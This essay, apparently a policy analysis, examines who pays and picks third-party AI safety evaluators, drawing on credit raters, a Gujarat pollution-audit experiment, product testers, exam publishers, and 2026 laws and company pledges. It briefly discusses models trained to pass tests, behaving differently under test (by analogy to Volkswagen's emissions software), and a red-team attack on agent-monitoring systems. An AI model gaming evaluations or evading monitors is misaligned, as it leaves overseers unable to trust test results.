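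The rating agencies argued that their reputation kept them honest. They said that no single issuer provided much of their income, and that nobody would pay for ratings investors didn't believe. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) tested this by comparing Moody's, which began charging bond issuers in 1970, with Standard & Poor's (S&P), which charged investors until 1974. Between those years, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings on average than Moody's did. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers too. If reputation had been enough, changing who paid should have made no difference. But S&P may have been too strict before the switch, so the study doesn't show that its new ratings were wrong.

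More competition may not help either. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous and predicted defaults less well. If developers choose their own evaluators, having more to choose from could lower standards too.

AI companies could prevent this kind of shopping by publicly naming every evaluator they approach, including those they don't hire. But AI evaluators lack one check that credit raters have. Bonds eventually default or get repaid, so anyone can count a rater's mistakes. If an evaluator calls a model's risk of catastrophe low and nothing happens, the evaluator may have been right or just lucky.

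### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence for a different arrangement comes from a two-year experiment in India by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013). The state of Gujarat required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and the factories chose and paid the auditors. Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules:

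1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest ones.

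Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. But some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the results can't be explained by more honest firms joining the scheme.

Re-checks would be the easiest part to copy for AI. If one evaluator falsified ten results and a second repeated a random fifth of all the tests, the second would have an 89% chance of re-checking at least one falsified result. The developer would have to keep the same version of the model available for the second run. Re-checks work less well for judgments than for physical measurements, such as engineers' readings from a chimney, because two careful evaluators may read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model is safe.

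### Product testers

Three well-known product testers have quite different arrangements.

| Tester | Who pays | Who picks the sample | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL (safety of electrical and other goods) | Manufacturers | Manufacturers submit samples, and UL later inspects factories | UL lists certified products, but the detailed report normally goes to the manufacturer |
| Consumer Reports (consumer goods) | Subscribers and donors | Its staff buy products anonymously in shops | Consumer Reports, which doesn't let companies use its ratings in advertisements |
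| Euro NCAP (car safety) | Governments, motoring clubs and other members, with manufacturers sponsoring some tests | Euro NCAP, from dealers or factory stock | Euro NCAP |

UL shows that an evaluator can take manufacturers' money and still be useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that UL's mark appears on 22 billion products a year. One of the paper's many authors works for UL Solutions. UL's standards are public, and its inspectors return to the factory to check that later products match the one UL tested. An AI evaluator could similarly repeat part of a test every few weeks and withdraw its certificate if the results got worse.

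Consumer Reports' anonymous shopping also works for AI models, but only those already on sale. An evaluator could use an ordinary customer account, so the developer wouldn't know which requests to treat specially.

Euro NCAP keeps making its tests harder and puts a date on each rating. Fiat's Punto got five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, mostly because the requirements had changed. AI tests need to change much faster. Designing a car for a test is also less of a problem than training a model for one. A stronger passenger compartment protects people in many real crashes, but a model that has memorised an answer may be no better at anything else.

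Products can also be designed to perform better in tests than in normal use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. European regulators later added tests on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to grade a random sample of a model's real work, with the users' permission.

### Exam publishers

Publishers of university entrance and professional exams keep their questions in a secure, private collection called an item bank. They measure how hard each new question is by including it, unscored, in real exams, which lets them put together different versions of an exam that are equally difficult. They also track how often they have used each question, and retire it if too many people have seen it or if it suddenly becomes easier, which suggests a leak.

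A bank of exam questions can be too small to stop test-takers from memorising much of it. In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take the computerised GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, and they memorised many of its questions. The publisher cut back the number of test sessions and sued Kaplan.

AI testing would use up a question bank much faster, because developers can log the questions. Suppose five developers each release a model every month, and an evaluator gives each model 200 unseen questions. That takes 12,000 questions a year, or $14.4 million at $1,200 each. If the evaluator gives all five models the same 200 questions on the same day and then retires them, it needs 2,400 questions a year, or $2.9 million. Trying out new questions is also harder, because a closed model's developer sees those too. Evaluators could try them on downloadable models run on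 their own computers, but these may not show how hard a question is for the best models.

The College Board publishes studies of what SAT scores predict. Similar studies should be possible for AI tests even though models change monthly, because the studies assess the test rather than any one model. A publisher could compare 20 past models' scores on a legal test with the number of errors lawyers found in each model's work. If the scores predicted the errors well, that would be a reason to trust the test for the next model, until developers began training models to do well on it.

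Candidates usually pay for their own exams, but universities and licensing bodies decide which exams count, so it is hard for candidates to shop for an easy one. Similarly, drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992, but they can't take a product to a more lenient American regulator.

### Minimum conditions and a common fund

Several of these ideas appear in proposals for AI evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, RAND and SecureBio, requires at minimum that evaluators have enough access and that their pay not depend on the result. People should not evaluate a developer if they or a close relative own shares in it.

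Even a small evaluator can follow these rules at little cost. But they still let the developer choose its evaluator. Even if the fee doesn't depend on this year's findings, the evaluator's hope of winning next year's contract may affect them.

A common fund could remove that pressure. The proposal in Tech Policy Press would have each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 levels. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. But companies would join voluntarily, so one that disliked the findings could stop paying.

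Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make payment compulsory. Their design is for independent verification organisations, bodies that a state recognises as qualified and independent enough to assess AI systems. It would work roughly like this:

1. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify, and for what kind of work.
2. A separately governed fund administrator collects fees from AI companies on a sliding scale.
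3. Qualified evaluators bid for each job with a written plan. The administrator compares prices only among bids that are good enough technically.
4. The company can object if an evaluator has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a replacement.
5. The administrator pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work. It doesn't need to see the findings.
6. The oversight body reviews a selection of finished evaluations, some of them at random.

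Evaluators would not be allowed to earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, or to sell a company advice on fixing the problems they find. They could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company would not pass just by withholding information. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

This is fairly close to the Gujarat rules, except that competitive bids replace random assignment in most cases. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest in the idea, since they work for organisations involved in AI evaluation and the fund would bring money to their field. Their design is also mainly a plan for institutions that don't exist yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* is more cautious. It says there is limited evidence on alternatives to payment by the audited company and recommends research before anyone settles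 on a model.

### Capacity, capture and cost

There may not be enough evaluators for any of these systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people evaluated the safety of leading models full-time. METR had at most about 50 staff, and Apollo Research about 20. Random assignment prevents shopping only if several evaluators are suitable. If just two groups can test a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, a company will soon know both well.

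Speed is a related difficulty. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a model about every two months on average. If an administrator held a round of bidding for each model, it would often finish after the release, so it would probably have to appoint evaluators for a year at a time and let them start whenever a new model was ready.

A fund also doesn't prevent capture, in which evaluators start to serve the industry they evaluate. Many evaluators have worked at AI companies, have friends there or hope to work there. They may also share the companies' views about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues object that current plans concentrate on catastrophes and neglect everyday harms. A central administrator could make capture easier, because a company or government would need to influence only one body. Fixed terms, published assignments and some separate funding for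 outsiders would help.

The leading companies can easily afford the fees. Cost is mainly a problem for small developers, which might give up on a product if they had to pay for a full audit. A sliding scale would reduce their fees but not the staff time an audit takes, so a lighter audit for low-risk products would be better.

### What the new laws require

Illinois has the strongest audit law so far. From 2028, SB 315 requires large developers of leading models to "annually retain a third party" (as quoted by Charnock and colleagues) to check their compliance with the law's safety requirements. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the companies, but the developer still hires the auditor and presumably pays it. "Financially independent" must therefore allow a fee, and the auditor's independence will depend heavily on how large a share of its income can come from one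 client.

California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, lets a state agency recognise verification organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. It doesn't require any AI company to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

Connecticut is starting a pilot in which the state can approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient assessor. The state could prevent that by assigning assessors at random. Kalkar and colleagues, who surveyed the laws, don't say who pays for the assessments in California or Connecticut.

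Congress is considering a stricter system. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

### What the companies have promised

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had already tried this on a small scale. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

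By October, Anthropic was embedding METR staff and working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. One of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

Accenture is the hardest case to reconcile with independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, at least four times what Tech Policy Press suggested one company should pay into a common fund. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it says pooled or government money would be better. No such fund exists yet, which reasonably explains why Anthropic is paying directly, but not why it chose Accenture.

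Accenture already uses Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, more than any other customer does. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help clients adopt Claude and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. Anthropic (2025) called these staff one of the world's largest groups of Claude specialists. Accenture is big enough to survive without the evaluation fees, but it earns money when businesses trust Claude.

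The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict with the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would probably prevent Accenture from evaluating Anthropic if it also covered joint sales to other clients.

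Evaluators who work inside a company can face pressure even without a sales partnership. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, some Boeing employees certified parts on behalf of the US aviation regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites internal surveys in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Embedded AI evaluators don't work for the developer, which should help, but they still need a way to report problems to someone outside it.

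The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on companies choosing their own auditors. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Further deadlines in January cover control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord isn't binding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), and there is no penalty for missing the dates (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). With four weeks to find an auditor, companies will probably turn to firms they already know.

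| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with compulsory yearly audits from 2028 | The developer | Presumably the developer |
| California SB 813 | Law, but using an evaluator is voluntary | Presumably the company, from a state-approved list | Probably the company |
| Connecticut pilot | Law, voluntary for companies | Presumably the company, from up to five that the state approves | Probably the company |
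| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Promised | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Anthropic and METR | Under way | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors, if it still refuses fees from developers |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Announced | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing its own money |
| White House accord | Voluntary, due by 31 December | Each company | Presumably each company |

None of these arrangements appears to use the random assignment or central pool that the Gujarat experiment tested. Companies could add re-checks without waiting for a new law. For example, Anthropic could let METR choose a random fifth of Accenture's tests, repeat them and publish any differences.
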